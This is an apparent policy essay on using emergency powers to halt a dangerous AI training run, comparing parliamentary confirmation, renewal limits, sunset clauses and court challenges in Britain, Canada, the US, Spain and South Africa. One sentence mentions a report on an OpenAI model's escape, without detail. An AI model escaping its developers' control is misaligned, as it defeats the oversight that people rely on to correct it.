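Canada combines the two. The government has to put a motion to confirm the emergency before each House within seven sitting days, and each House has to start debating it on the next sitting day. If either House votes no, the emergency ends that day. But the law sets no date for the vote. Courthouse Libraries BC, a legal information service, explains that debate continues until there are no more speakers or the government forces it to close. Twenty MPs or ten senators can also demand a vote on ending the emergency, which their House has to consider within three sitting days and debate for no more than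 ten hours. That House can then end the emergency alone.

The first parliamentary vote can take a week, as it did in Canada in February 2022. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency to clear protesters' trucks from Ottawa and from border crossings. The parliamentary record on openparliament.ca shows that a minister presented the motion on 16 February, with written reasons and a report on consultations with the provinces. MPs began debating it the next day. According to *In the News*, a newspaper published by the party CPC(M-L), they could not sit on Friday because of a police operation around the building, so they sat through the weekend. On 21 February they confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151. The opposition Conservatives also filed a motion to revoke it.

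The Senate was still debating the emergency on 23 February when the government ended it, about three weeks before it would have expired, so the Senate never voted on it. Under the British rule, the emergency measures would have lapsed at the end of 22 February, because the papers were laid on 16 February and the Senate hadn't approved the measures. Losing the measures a day earlier would have mattered little in Ottawa, where the police had already cleared the streets. It would matter more to a government still examining a dangerous model, because the developer could resume training the next morning.

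### How *Chadha* strengthened the president

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each House and didn't go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for this in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had allowed him to stay. The House of Representatives then voted to overturn that decision, under a law that let either House do so.

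The Court held that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, legislation has to pass both Houses and then go to the president, who can sign or veto it. A concurrent resolution passes both Houses but does not go to the president, so the same reasoning applied to the emergencies law. In 1985 Congress amended that law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each House.

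In 2019, both Houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed their resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The statute also requires each House to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but Congress has treated this as optional.

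The same law gives Congress a fast procedure, but it's slow for a training halt. In each House, a committee has 15 days to report on a resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. If both Houses used all their time, one after the other, a resolution would take at least 36 days to reach the president. A set of British emergency regulations would have expired by then.

A president who based a training halt on a national emergency could thus keep the emergency going with the support of 34 senators and one notice a year. (The halt itself would rest on powers in other laws, which the declaration unlocks, and the president has to name the ones the government will use.) The president could also end the emergency by proclamation on any day, without asking Congress. A halt under the American rule would therefore be easy to continue, which might appeal to supporters of a pause, but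 also easy to abandon. AI companies would need to persuade only the president, whereas in Britain they would need to persuade a majority of MPs or peers.

### Judging AI evidence within a week

In February 2022, Canadian MPs could see the trucks outside Parliament. The British MPs in the example would have only a minister's account of a half-trained model that might soon help people attack the electricity grid, and a week to decide whether to believe it.

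To judge the claim, they would need to know what the government's scientists asked the model to do, how often it succeeded and how much expert help it needed. They would also need some idea of how capable it would be by the end of its training, which even its developer couldn't forecast with confidence. Independent experts would also struggle to answer these questions in a week. METR's report on the OpenAI escape, for example, appeared weeks after the disclosure.

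Some of the evidence might also have to stay secret. A full account of the test could teach criminals how to attack the grid or reveal how the developer trains its models, and the original warning might have come from an intelligence agency. British law requires little disclosure, and the minister's statement at the start of the regulations doesn't have to include the evidence. In Canada, MPs at least receive a written explanation. French law goes further, giving both chambers copies of the measures without delay and letting them demand more information. In South Africa the debate is public, which could make secret evidence hard to use at all.

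Canada also has a procedure for secret orders. If the cabinet lawfully withholds an emergency order from publication, the order goes within two days to a committee of MPs and senators from several parties, who swear an oath of secrecy and consider it in private. The committee can cancel or amend the order by its own vote for the next 30 days. This procedure would suit an order to stop one named training run. But the committee can't help with the first vote unless it has already been set up, and in 2022 the two Houses set it up only in March, after the emergency had ended.

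British ministers could do something similar without changing the law. They could show the evidence to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who already see classified material, and ask it to tell both Houses whether the evidence supports the halt. They could also ask the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to examine the latest saved copy of the model and publish its conclusions without the dangerous details. Opponents might distrust a government body, so having an outside evaluator repeat the main tests would help. This would work in six days only if the testers already had security clearance and access to the developer's systems.

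By 8 March, legislators only have to decide whether the evidence justifies waiting until 30 March, not whether the model is dangerous. Since a 30-day order would delay the model in the earlier example by only two weeks to a month, they could reasonably approve a first halt on fairly weak evidence if the possible harm were severe. That argument weakens with each renewal, because the total delay grows and the government has had more time to investigate.

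A vote in favour also does not show that legislators found the evidence convincing. In 2022 Trudeau suggested that he would treat the vote as a test of confidence in his government, so some MPs may have been deciding whether they wanted an election. A British government with a large majority could probably win the first Commons vote on a training halt even with weak evidence. The Lords would be a harder test, because governments rarely have a majority there and peers do not face election.

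### The 2026 review of the British limits

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), the call for views that closed in October, describes the 7-day and 30-day limits but contains no question about them. Its questions cover whether the main conditions for making emergency regulations are still appropriate and whether the rules for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland work well. Anyone who thought Parliament needed longer to examine technical evidence had to say so in a general comments box limited to 250 words. Changing either limit would require an Act of Parliament.

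The limits have come under little pressure because no government has ever used these powers. Ministers prefer emergency laws written for particular sectors, such as energy or water, and Britain has no such law for AI. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* found no case for a fundamental overhaul of the Act and described emergency regulations as a temporary solution at most.

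The public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic has since recommended that ministers review whether the powers could provide an interim framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law with its own safeguards. The call for views asked for evidence on that recommendation, and the government has promised to publish its response within 12 weeks of the closing date, which means by 27 December 2026.

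## Renewing emergency measures and the limits on renewal

Because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets no limit on renewals, a British training halt could last for years if both Houses approved new regulations every 30 days.

Other countries handle renewal differently. South Africa's National Assembly can extend a state of emergency by up to three months at a time. Each extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of all its members. The table shows what a two-year halt would need under four rules.

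| Rule | Renewals in two years | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 30-day regulations | 24 | A majority of those voting in each House, every time |
| US, national emergency | 1 | The president |
| South Africa, 21 days and then three months at a time | 8 | More than half of all Assembly members once, then 60% of them seven times |
| A hard cap of 90 days | None possible after day 90 | The legislature, by passing a new law |

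### The British argument over a 90-day cap

MPs considered a hard cap on 10 February 2004, in a committee debate on the bill that became the 2004 Act. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) reproduces the debate.

Richard Allan, a Liberal Democrat, wanted to stop ministers from renewing emergency regulations at all. He accepted that a government might need its powers for more than 30 days, but thought it should then ask Parliament for them in the ordinary way. His model was the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament passed after the attacks of 11 September. If renewal were allowed, he thought, ministers would be tempted to claim that Parliament was short of time and renew the same regulations repeatedly. He did not think regular votes would be much of a check, because a government with a majority would keep winning them.

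Oliver Heald, a Conservative, proposed a milder limit, under which any series of regulations about the same emergency would lapse after 90 days and ministers could not make more. He argued that this would give the government plenty of time to pass a bill, and that Britain did not have bush fires that lasted 100 days. He also reminded the committee that the powers were severe, since ministers could take or destroy people's property without compensation and restrict their movements.

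Douglas Alexander, the minister answering for the government, called any such limit "arbitrary and inflexible". If an emergency outlasted the cap by a few days, he argued, Parliament would have to pass an Act needed only for those days. If an emergency looked short at first but turned out to be long, ministers might have no time to prepare a bill before the regulations lapsed. And because emergencies change, a new Act might be out of date by the time Parliament passed it. Alexander thought the bill already had enough safeguards, because each new set of regulations would have to meet the legal conditions again and Parliament would vote on it. Under the 1920 law, he said, a monthly royal proclamation had been enough to keep regulations in force.

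The debate became bad-tempered. Heald accused the minister of "lazy complacency", and Alexander told Heald and Allan that their real grievance was Labour's majority. Allan replied that the Act might last for 50 years or more, and that a less democratic party might one day hold its powers. He withdrew his amendments, but Heald insisted on a vote and lost nine to seven.

For a training halt, Alexander's best argument is that circumstances change. A minister who remakes the regulations every month can update the computing threshold each time, whereas a threshold written into an Act would soon be out of date. An Act could solve most of this problem by letting a regulator change the threshold. His worry about emergencies that outlast the cap by a few days is less relevant, because a government planning a two-year pause knows on the first day that 90 days will not be enough.

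Heald's 90 days would be tight, though. The 2001 Act became law on 14 December, 94 days after the attacks, so emergency regulations made on 11 September would have lapsed a few days before it was in force. Allan told the committee that Parliament had passed the Act well within 90 days, which is right if the count starts at the bill's introduction, about a month before it became law. A licensing law for AI would probably take longer to write than the 2001 Act, although Parliament could pass a one-page Act that simply prolonged the halt.

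The amendment would also have left unclear what counts as one emergency. If a second company started a similar training run on day 80, a minister might call that a new emergency and begin another 90 days.

### Twenty-four votes in a row

If each renewal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a British halt lasts two years is p²⁴. Raising p from 95% to 99% raises that chance from 29% to 79%, and a 90% chance would require p to be about 99.6%. Each renewal requires approval from both Houses, so a two-year halt would take 48 votes. If each vote independently had a 95% chance of passing, the chance of all 48 votes passing would be about 9%.

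These votes would not be independent, because mostly the same people would be voting on the same question under instructions from the same parties. That makes a long run of successes more likely than the formula gives. Suppose the government is equally likely to have a safe majority, with which every renewal passes, or a shaky one, with which each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The average chance for any single vote is still 95%, but the chance that all 24 pass rises to 54%.

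Support can also decline over time. By the sixth month the original warning is no longer new, the costs are clearer and the companies have had time to lobby. If the chance of renewal starts at 99% and falls by half a percentage point with each vote, it is still 87.5% at the last vote, but the chance of passing every vote is only 18%.

The 2004 Act doesn't stop a minister from making new regulations after Parliament has rejected the old ones, provided the emergency still meets the conditions. But a company could restart its training run before new regulations are made, and overruling a parliamentary vote in this way more than once would be politically risky for a minister.

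In a country like Britain, where governments usually control the Commons, each of the first few renewals would probably have a better than 95% chance of passing. After that, the danger comes from a few events that change many votes at once, such as an election, a new prime minister or a revolt in the governing party. The minister may also lose interest. A 30-day halt lapses if the government does nothing, whereas a government that wanted to end a permanent halt would have to repeal it and defend the decision.

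Longer renewal periods require fewer votes. If each vote has a 95% chance of passing, a halt renewed every six months would need three renewals to last two years and would have an 86% chance of getting them all. The gain would be smaller if political support falls with time rather than with the number of votes, since a government that would have lost a vote in month five might lose one in month six instead. Longer periods also give the legislature fewer chances to end a halt that has turned out to be a mistake.

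### Spain's six votes and its six-month extension

Spain tried both short and long extensions in 2020. In March the government declared a state of alarm over Covid-19, and the Congress of Deputies extended it six times, usually by about 15 days. In March, 321 of the 350 deputies voted for the first extension and none voted against. The two extensions in April got 270 and 269 votes, and the three in May and June got 178, 177 and 177. By then the government was bargaining with small parties over each vote, and it let the emergency end on 21 June.

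The renewals all passed, but the fifth vote was much closer than the first three would have led anyone to expect, with 162 deputies voting against. Infections were falling by then, so deputies had good reasons to change their minds. With a training halt, it would be harder to tell whether support was falling because the danger had passed or because people had become bored with it.

When a second wave of infections arrived that autumn, the government declared a new state of alarm and asked Congress for a single six-month extension. Congress approved it on 29 October by 194 votes to 53, with 99 abstentions. The extension ran until 9 May 2021, and the prime minister had to report to Congress every two months.

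In October 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to four that this six-month extension was unconstitutional. The judges objected that Congress had agreed to the whole period without knowing which restrictions would apply, where, or for how long. Congress had left those decisions largely to the presidents of Spain's regions and given up its chance to review them at regular intervals. The constitution's 15-day limit applies to the government's own declaration, and the judges did not object to the length of the extension as such.

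A six-month training halt might survive that reasoning better than the Covid measures did. If the order banned training above a stated threshold and named who had to obey it, legislators could know exactly what they were prolonging. Their legal position would be weaker if they let a regulator decide later which companies to stop. The Covid ruling came more than five months after the emergency had ended. With a similar delay, an AI company that won its case would do so only after the halt was over.

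### Majorities that rise over time

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different check in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about how democracies should respond to terrorist attacks. The government could act alone for about a week. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two months. A further two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the next 70%, and every one after that 80%.

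Ackerman expected legislators to support almost anything in the first days after an attack, and wanted to stop emergency rule from becoming normal afterwards. If each renewal needs a larger majority, the government will soon need its opponents' votes, so it has a reason to treat them fairly from the start. He would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. In a training halt, this could help persuade sceptical legislators that the secret evidence was sound.

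Here is how his steps would apply to the halt that began on 1 March, if the House of Commons were the only chamber and each percentage referred to all 650 MPs.

| Vote | Share needed | MPs needed | If it passes, the halt lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | More than half | 326 | 8 May |
| 8 May | 60% | 390 | 8 July |
| 8 July | 70% | 455 | 8 September |
| 8 September | 80% | 520 | 8 November |
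| Every two months from 8 November | 80% | 520 | Two months later each time |

A two-year halt would need twelve votes, nine of them at 80%. Labour won 411 seats at the 2024 election, a very large majority by British standards. With those seats it could have carried the first two votes alone, but would have needed 44 MPs from other parties in July and 109 in September. Since the Conservatives won 121 seats and Sinn Féin's seven MPs do not take their seats, the September vote would have needed either some Conservative support or practically every other MP.

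So Ackerman's rule would probably allow a halt of two to six months, and longer only if the main parties agreed. That would be long enough to investigate an incident, and at most just long enough for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. A pause of several years would need a level of agreement that is rare on any subject. In the September 2026 poll of American adults, half wanted a pause, far short of 80%.

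This rule would make the halt easier for AI companies to end. From September, 131 MPs could end it by voting against it or staying away, so lobbyists would need to win over only a fifth of the House. But a halt that won the support of 80% of the House would look very secure, which would give companies more reason to plan for a long one and foreign governments more reason to take it seriously.

Ackerman's rising thresholds suit an emergency that fades, as the fear after a terrorist attack usually does if no other attack follows. But chips and training methods keep improving during a training halt, so an uncontrolled restart may be more dangerous after eight months than after two. The rule would then make the halt harder to renew as ending it became more dangerous. Defenders of the rule could fairly answer that a government that can't persuade four-fifths of legislators after six months should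 be using an ordinary law.

The rule would push the government towards ordinary legislation. In Britain, a bill needs only a simple majority in the Commons, so from May onwards it would take fewer MPs to pass an Act continuing the halt than to renew the emergency. The effect would be weaker in the United States, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto them.

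Spain's first Covid emergency gives a rough idea of how the steps might work. Under Ackerman's rule, the simple-majority period would have run out around 21 May 2020, and the next extension would have needed the votes of 210 of the 350 deputies. The government had 177, so the emergency would have ended about a month earlier than it did unless the government had compromised to win another 33 votes.

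South Africa's constitution already contains a milder version, but the government avoided it during the pandemic. It declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act, instead of a state of emergency. After the first three months, the Act let a minister extend the state of disaster one month at a time without a vote in the National Assembly. Because one minister could renew it alone, it lasted 750 days, from 15 March 2020 to 4 April 2022, with more than twenty extensions. This is about as close as any country has come to the chain of renewals that a two-year British halt would need.

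### Emergencies that never end

American presidents can also renew emergencies alone, and have done so for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every declaration made under the 1976 law. Of the 65 that presidents made between November 1979 and May 2020, at least 30 were still in force in June 2026, and twelve of those were more than twenty years old. Presidents have issued 46 annual notices to continue the oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis. The Preamble's undated *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of current emergencies at 48.

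A president can still let an emergency lapse through carelessness. An emergency about Iranian oil, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. A two-month lapse in a training halt would give a company enough time to complete a good part of a training run.

An American training halt might not last for decades as the old emergencies have. Most of those emergencies support economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a law of 1977. The sanctions freeze the property of foreign governments, officials and armed groups, who have few supporters in Congress. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), presidents declared only five emergencies outside IEEPA before 2019, and all five followed sudden events.

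Emergencies that mainly affected Americans have often been much shorter than those behind sanctions. In 2005, the emergency that suspended wage rules for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. Barack Obama declared one over swine flu in October 2009 and never renewed it. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, after about three years. The main exception is the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the 11 September attacks, which was still in force in 2026. A training halt would affect some of the country's richest companies, so the shorter domestic emergencies are probably a better guide than the sanctions.

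One of the long-lived emergencies began in August 2001, when the statute behind American export controls was about to expire and President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force until Congress acted. Presidents renewed it every year, and Congress passed a permanent replacement only in 2018. The Brennan Center's list includes five earlier emergencies with the same title, which lasted from seven weeks to more than six years. Congress was in no hurry because the government could administer export controls perfectly well under emergency powers. When renewal requires little of anyone, a stopgap meant to last a few months can last 17 years.

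Parliamentary votes do not always prevent this. Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament, the Knesset, now renews it every year. *Permanent Emergency* argues that these votes, which should be occasions to reconsider the emergency, have become routine.

Routine renewals can fail suddenly, for reasons that have little to do with the emergency. Since 1967, Israel has used emergency regulations to apply much of its law to Israeli settlers in the West Bank, and the Knesset usually renewed them easily every five years. In June 2022 it voted against renewal by 58 to 52. Most of the opposition supported the regulations but voted against them to embarrass the government. The government then dissolved the Knesset, partly because Israeli law automatically prolongs expiring legislation around an election. Renewal of a training halt could fail in the same way if an opposition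 party that favoured the halt saw a chance to bring down the government.

### Whether sunset clauses end anything

Legislatures also put sunset clauses in ordinary Acts, especially those on terrorism, with mixed results. In October 2001 the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, under which 16 sections on surveillance were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new end date. It kept extending those two, along with a related power from 2004, until March 2020. Then the two chambers failed to agree on a new text, and all three powers lapsed.

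Canada's Parliament let two powers expire much sooner. The Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 allowed preventive arrests and compulsory questioning before a judge, but both powers were set to lapse after about five years. In February 2007 the House of Commons voted by 159 to 124 against extending them. The police had hardly used either power, which made it easier to argue that the country could manage without them. Parliament brought both back in 2013.

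Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and required a Commons vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and in October 2021 they agreed without a formal vote. Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022, when the two years ended and the government chose not to seek an extension.

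These few prominent cases can't show how often sunset clauses work in general, but they suggest that a sunset clause rarely ends a power the government still wants and regularly uses. Emily Berman, a law professor, reached a similar view of the American laws in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), arguing that the expiry dates had seldom produced the serious reassessment their supporters promised.

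Jacob Gersen was more hopeful in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they face a newly recognised risk, because they can learn from the first version before deciding on the next. Frontier AI fits that description well. But a legislature learns only if someone gathers evidence between votes, and twenty-four debates about the original warning would be nearly useless. The votes would be more useful if a regulator tested the halted model and published its results before each renewal.

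### What happened when a 150-day limit ran out

The United States tested a hard cap in 2026, in its tariff policy. In 2025, Donald Trump had used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country, arguing that America's trade deficit was a national emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had to refund the importers who had paid them.

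On the same day, Trump switched to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff of up to 15% for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it. His new 10% tariff took effect on 24 February and was due to end at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026). The proclamation, quoted in *Understanding the New Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), provided for an extension only by Act of Congress.

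Congress did not extend the president's tariffs beyond their 150-day limit. Even some of his allies had doubts about writing them into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress’s Problem* (2026). By July the midterm elections were less than four months away, and voters were unhappy about the cost of living. The tariffs expired and new duties replaced them, according to Oman Observer's *New tariffs as old ones expire* (2026).

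The cap therefore ended the tariff, but the policy of taxing imports continued. As the old tariff expired, new tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on goods from 60 countries, which supply 99% of American imports (Wiseman and Anderson, 2026, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*). The new tariffs rest on section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair trade practices. They can last four years, or longer if an industry that benefits from them asks for them to continue.

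Officials had prepared for this from the beginning. On the day of the ruling, the Treasury secretary said that a combination of older trade laws would leave tariff revenue for 2026 "virtually unchanged" (Axios, *Trump imposes global 10% tariff after Supreme Court loss*, 2026). That was optimistic, at least at first, since monthly revenue fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April (Wiseman, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026).

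The cap still made a difference, because the government had to give new reasons. Section 301 requires a finding that a country has behaved unfairly, so officials accused all 60 countries of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. They published the proposal in June, and some countries tightened their rules before the tariffs began. India's rate fell from 12.5% to 10% as a result.

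Opponents could also challenge the new reasons. Two small importers planned to argue in the Court of International Trade that the government had not properly established its cases against dozens of countries, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026). Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* describes another objection, that the report behind the tariffs does not meet the statute's requirements.

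Section 122 served as a bridge to an older law rather than a new one, which counts against the claim that emergency powers can only hold a situation until the legislature passes dedicated legislation. But American trade law offers unusually many alternatives. S&P Global's *Picture this* (2026) names three sections, 301, 232 and 338, that let the administration add or change tariffs without asking Congress. To continue a training halt past a hard cap in the same way, a government would need at least one other existing power that could stop the same training runs, and it would have to start preparing the legal case for using that power within days of the first order.

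## Showing in court that the emergency still exists

The company could challenge a British halt in court even if Parliament approved every set of emergency regulations. These regulations are secondary legislation, so judges can strike them down, which they can't do to an Act of Parliament. Each new set must meet the legal conditions again and gives the company a new decision to challenge.

The Paymaster General, Penny Mordaunt, gave the risk of losing in court as one reason for not using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 against Covid-19, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020).

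### The British conditions on days 1, 90 and 700

On 1 March the minister could plausibly say there was no time to arrange an Order in Council. That claim would be hard to believe at a renewal, because the government would have known the expiry date for 30 days. The King would therefore make the later regulations on ministers' advice. By day 700 the government would be on its twenty-fourth set of regulations.

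| Condition | Day 1 | Day 90 | Day 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency exists or is about to | A test suggests the model could soon help people attack the grid | The company could finish the run in two to three months | The company could repeat the whole run in about two weeks |
| The halt is necessary | Nobody has had time to try anything else | Supervised training might be enough | The government has had almost two years to protect the grid |
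| The need is urgent | The run continues until someone stops it | The run can resume the day after a lapse | The same, but Parliament has had almost two years to pass a law |
| Existing law is inadequate | Britain has no law written to stop a training run | Probably the same | Depends on what Parliament has passed |
| The halt is proportionate | One model is a month late | One model is three months late | The company has gone almost two years without a new frontier model |

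The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency in a way that helps the government. An emergency can be a situation as well as an event, and it is enough that the situation may cause deaths or disrupt the energy supply. The government can argue that a company holding a saved copy of a dangerous model and the chips to finish it is such a situation. The situation would still exist on day 700, and the danger might be closer. The two-week figure in the table uses the lower of the earlier estimates of progress.

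Other events could end the emergency. Engineers might fix the weakness in the grid, or a foreign company might release an equally capable model without any attacks following. If attacks did follow, Britain would certainly have an emergency, but the halt would do little to stop it.

The government will find it harder to show necessity as alternatives appear. Ready Scotland, the Scottish Government's emergency-planning service, says that anyone requesting emergency powers must show why existing powers or a voluntary approach would not work well enough. If the company promised to delay its run, as Anthropic did in November 2026, a judge might ask why the government still needed to compel it. The government could answer that the company is free to change its mind.

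The condition about existing law is lenient. The government only has to show that existing law "might be insufficiently effective", although the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* describe a presumption against emergency regulations where existing law is adequate. A new power to close data centres, like the one described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, would probably make emergency regulations unnecessary. A weaker law could cause more trouble for the government. If it let officials inspect and test models but not stop their training, the company could argue that Parliament had considered the danger and chosen supervision.

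Proportionality depends on both the harm the halt prevents and the burden it imposes. That burden grows every month, but so does the amount of training a company could do on the day it restarts. The government would have a better chance of defending the order in court if it narrowed the order as it learned more, for example by exempting models that its testers had found harmless.

### Urgency after Parliament has had time to act

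It may be hard to show that emergency regulations are still urgently needed when Parliament has had almost two years to pass a law. British ministers argued for a strict reading of urgency in March 2020. Michael Gove, then a Cabinet Office minister, later told MPs that the Act was for a "bolt from the blue" and not for a developing threat. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who ran the government's business in the Commons, said that the virus had been known about too early to qualify as an emergency. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he added that legal experts thought a government able to introduce emergency legislation should do so instead of using the Act.

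David Davis, a Conservative MP who had been in the Commons when it passed the Act, objected the same day. According to Hansard's *Thursday 19th March 2020* (2020), he said that neither he nor a number of public lawyers read the Act that way. The legal experts who gave evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee also thought the government was wrong. The committee noted that the Act compares emergency regulations with existing laws, not with laws Parliament might have time to pass. It concluded that avoiding the Act looked like a political choice.

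On the ministers' reading, a training halt might fail on the first day, because researchers have warned publicly about dangerous AI for years. It would almost certainly fail at the first renewal, because a government in a hurry could replace emergency regulations with a short Act in roughly the 30 days they last. Officials drafted the Coronavirus Bill in about three and a half weeks, and Parliament passed it within a week.

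No court has settled the argument, since no government has used these powers. The committee's reading fits the wording better, because the wording requires the need for the halt to be urgent. If the company can resume training the day after the halt lapses, the need is as urgent on day 700 as on day 1. But judges who accept this could still hold the delay against the government when they consider proportionality, if the need is urgent because it never introduced a bill. A government with a bill already before Parliament would be in a much better position.

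Ministers may not stick to the 2020 reading. The UK Government has said it broadly agrees with the Covid inquiry's recommendations, including the one about reviewing the Act.

### The American eviction ban

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question during the pandemic. In March 2020, Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from homes with federal support or federally backed loans. The ban expired in July and Congress did not renew it. In September, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a wider ban that covered rented homes across the country. A landlord who broke it risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

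| Period | Who authorised the ban |
|---|---|
| March to July 2020 | Congress, for 120 days |
| August 2020 | Nobody |
| September to December 2020 | The CDC |
| January 2021 | Congress, which extended the CDC's ban by a month |
| February to July 2021 | The CDC, in three extensions |
| 1 and 2 August 2021 | Nobody |
| 3 to 26 August 2021 | The CDC, in a narrower ban meant to last until 3 October |

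The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets it make regulations to stop diseases from spreading between states. It reasoned that evicted tenants would move and some would carry the virus across state lines. Landlords sued, and on 5 May 2021 a federal judge ruled that the law did not allow the ban. But she left the ban in force while the government appealed.

On 29 June the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to end the ban immediately. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast a deciding vote although he agreed with the landlords about the law. The ban had only a few weeks left, and he thought officials could use them to distribute rental assistance that Congress had funded. He warned that any extension past 31 July would need new legislation. Congress passed none, the ban expired, and three days later the CDC brought it back for counties with high levels of infection.

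The US Supreme Court ended the federal eviction ban on 26 August 2021, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority held that a law whose examples of permitted measures included fumigation and pest extermination could not support a ban covering at least 80% of the country. Congress had to authorise such an important power clearly, so continuing the ban required a new law. The majority also found that the landlords' losses had grown while the government's reasons had weakened, because officials had been given three more months to distribute rental assistance.

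Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that the new ban was much better targeted than the old one. Fewer than 20% of counties would have met the new ban's test for high infection in late June, compared with more than 90% in August, after the Delta variant had spread. He also thought that when Congress extended the CDC's ban in December 2020, it had shown no objection to the agency's reading of the 1944 law.

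So the ban ended while infections were rising. The majority held only that the CDC lacked the power to impose it, not that the emergency was over. That reasoning would threaten an American training halt based on an old law written for another purpose. It would be less help to a company challenging a halt in Britain, because the 2004 Act gives ministers wide powers.

The CDC's ban also shows that judges can tolerate a legally weak measure if it is about to end. It lasted almost a year, and the deciding vote to keep it in place in June depended on it having only weeks left. In 2010, though, an American judge blocked a six-month pause in deepwater oil drilling within a month. A government that describes each 30-day order as the last will probably persuade a court once or twice.

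A British government would have an important advantage over the CDC in court, because both Houses of Parliament would have approved every set of its regulations, whereas Congress approved the CDC's ban for only one month. The monthly votes do, however, make a British halt politically fragile.

### When a successful halt leaves no visible danger

If a halt works, nobody uses the halted model to attack the power grid. After two years without an attack, the company can argue that the danger was never real, and the government can't point to the attacks the halt prevented.

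The government can reply that a danger lasts as long as its cause. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted something close to this in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had let the Home Secretary detain without trial foreigners he suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they might face torture abroad. The power would lapse unless Parliament renewed it after 15 months and then every year. To use it, the government had to suspend part of the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments may do that only in a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

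By 2004 al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain, and ministers had told Parliament in the first months that they knew of no specific threat. The judges still accepted, by eight to one, that the emergency was real. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) quotes Lord Hope's explanation that the threat of attacks was itself a current emergency, even though the attacks were not yet imminent. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted that terrorists might kill many people, but did not think they could destroy the country's institutions or its existence as a community. A credible warning about losing control of superintelligence would meet his test, though a warning about attacks on the grid might not.

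The government still lost, because a majority found the detention scheme disproportionate. The judges rejected the argument that only ministers and Parliament could decide what response was needed. They found that the scheme did not cover British suspects, although many of them posed the same threat, and that it let detainees leave and continue their activities in another country. It was also broad enough to cover people linked to groups that had nothing to do with the emergency.

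A careless training halt could have the same three faults. It might stop one company while a rival trained a similar model, or let the company move its partly trained model to a data centre abroad and finish training it there. It might also set a computing threshold so low that it covered models nobody considered dangerous. A government that wanted its halt to last would do better to avoid these faults in its first order than to collect more evidence of the original danger.

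The detainees were not freed immediately after they won, because British courts can declare an Act incompatible with human rights but can't strike it down. Four days after the ruling, the government said it would ask Parliament to renew the power, according to Hansard (2004). Most of the men who brought the case stayed in detention until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with a new law. A company that defeated emergency regulations in court could restart training much sooner, unless the judges postponed the effect of their ruling.

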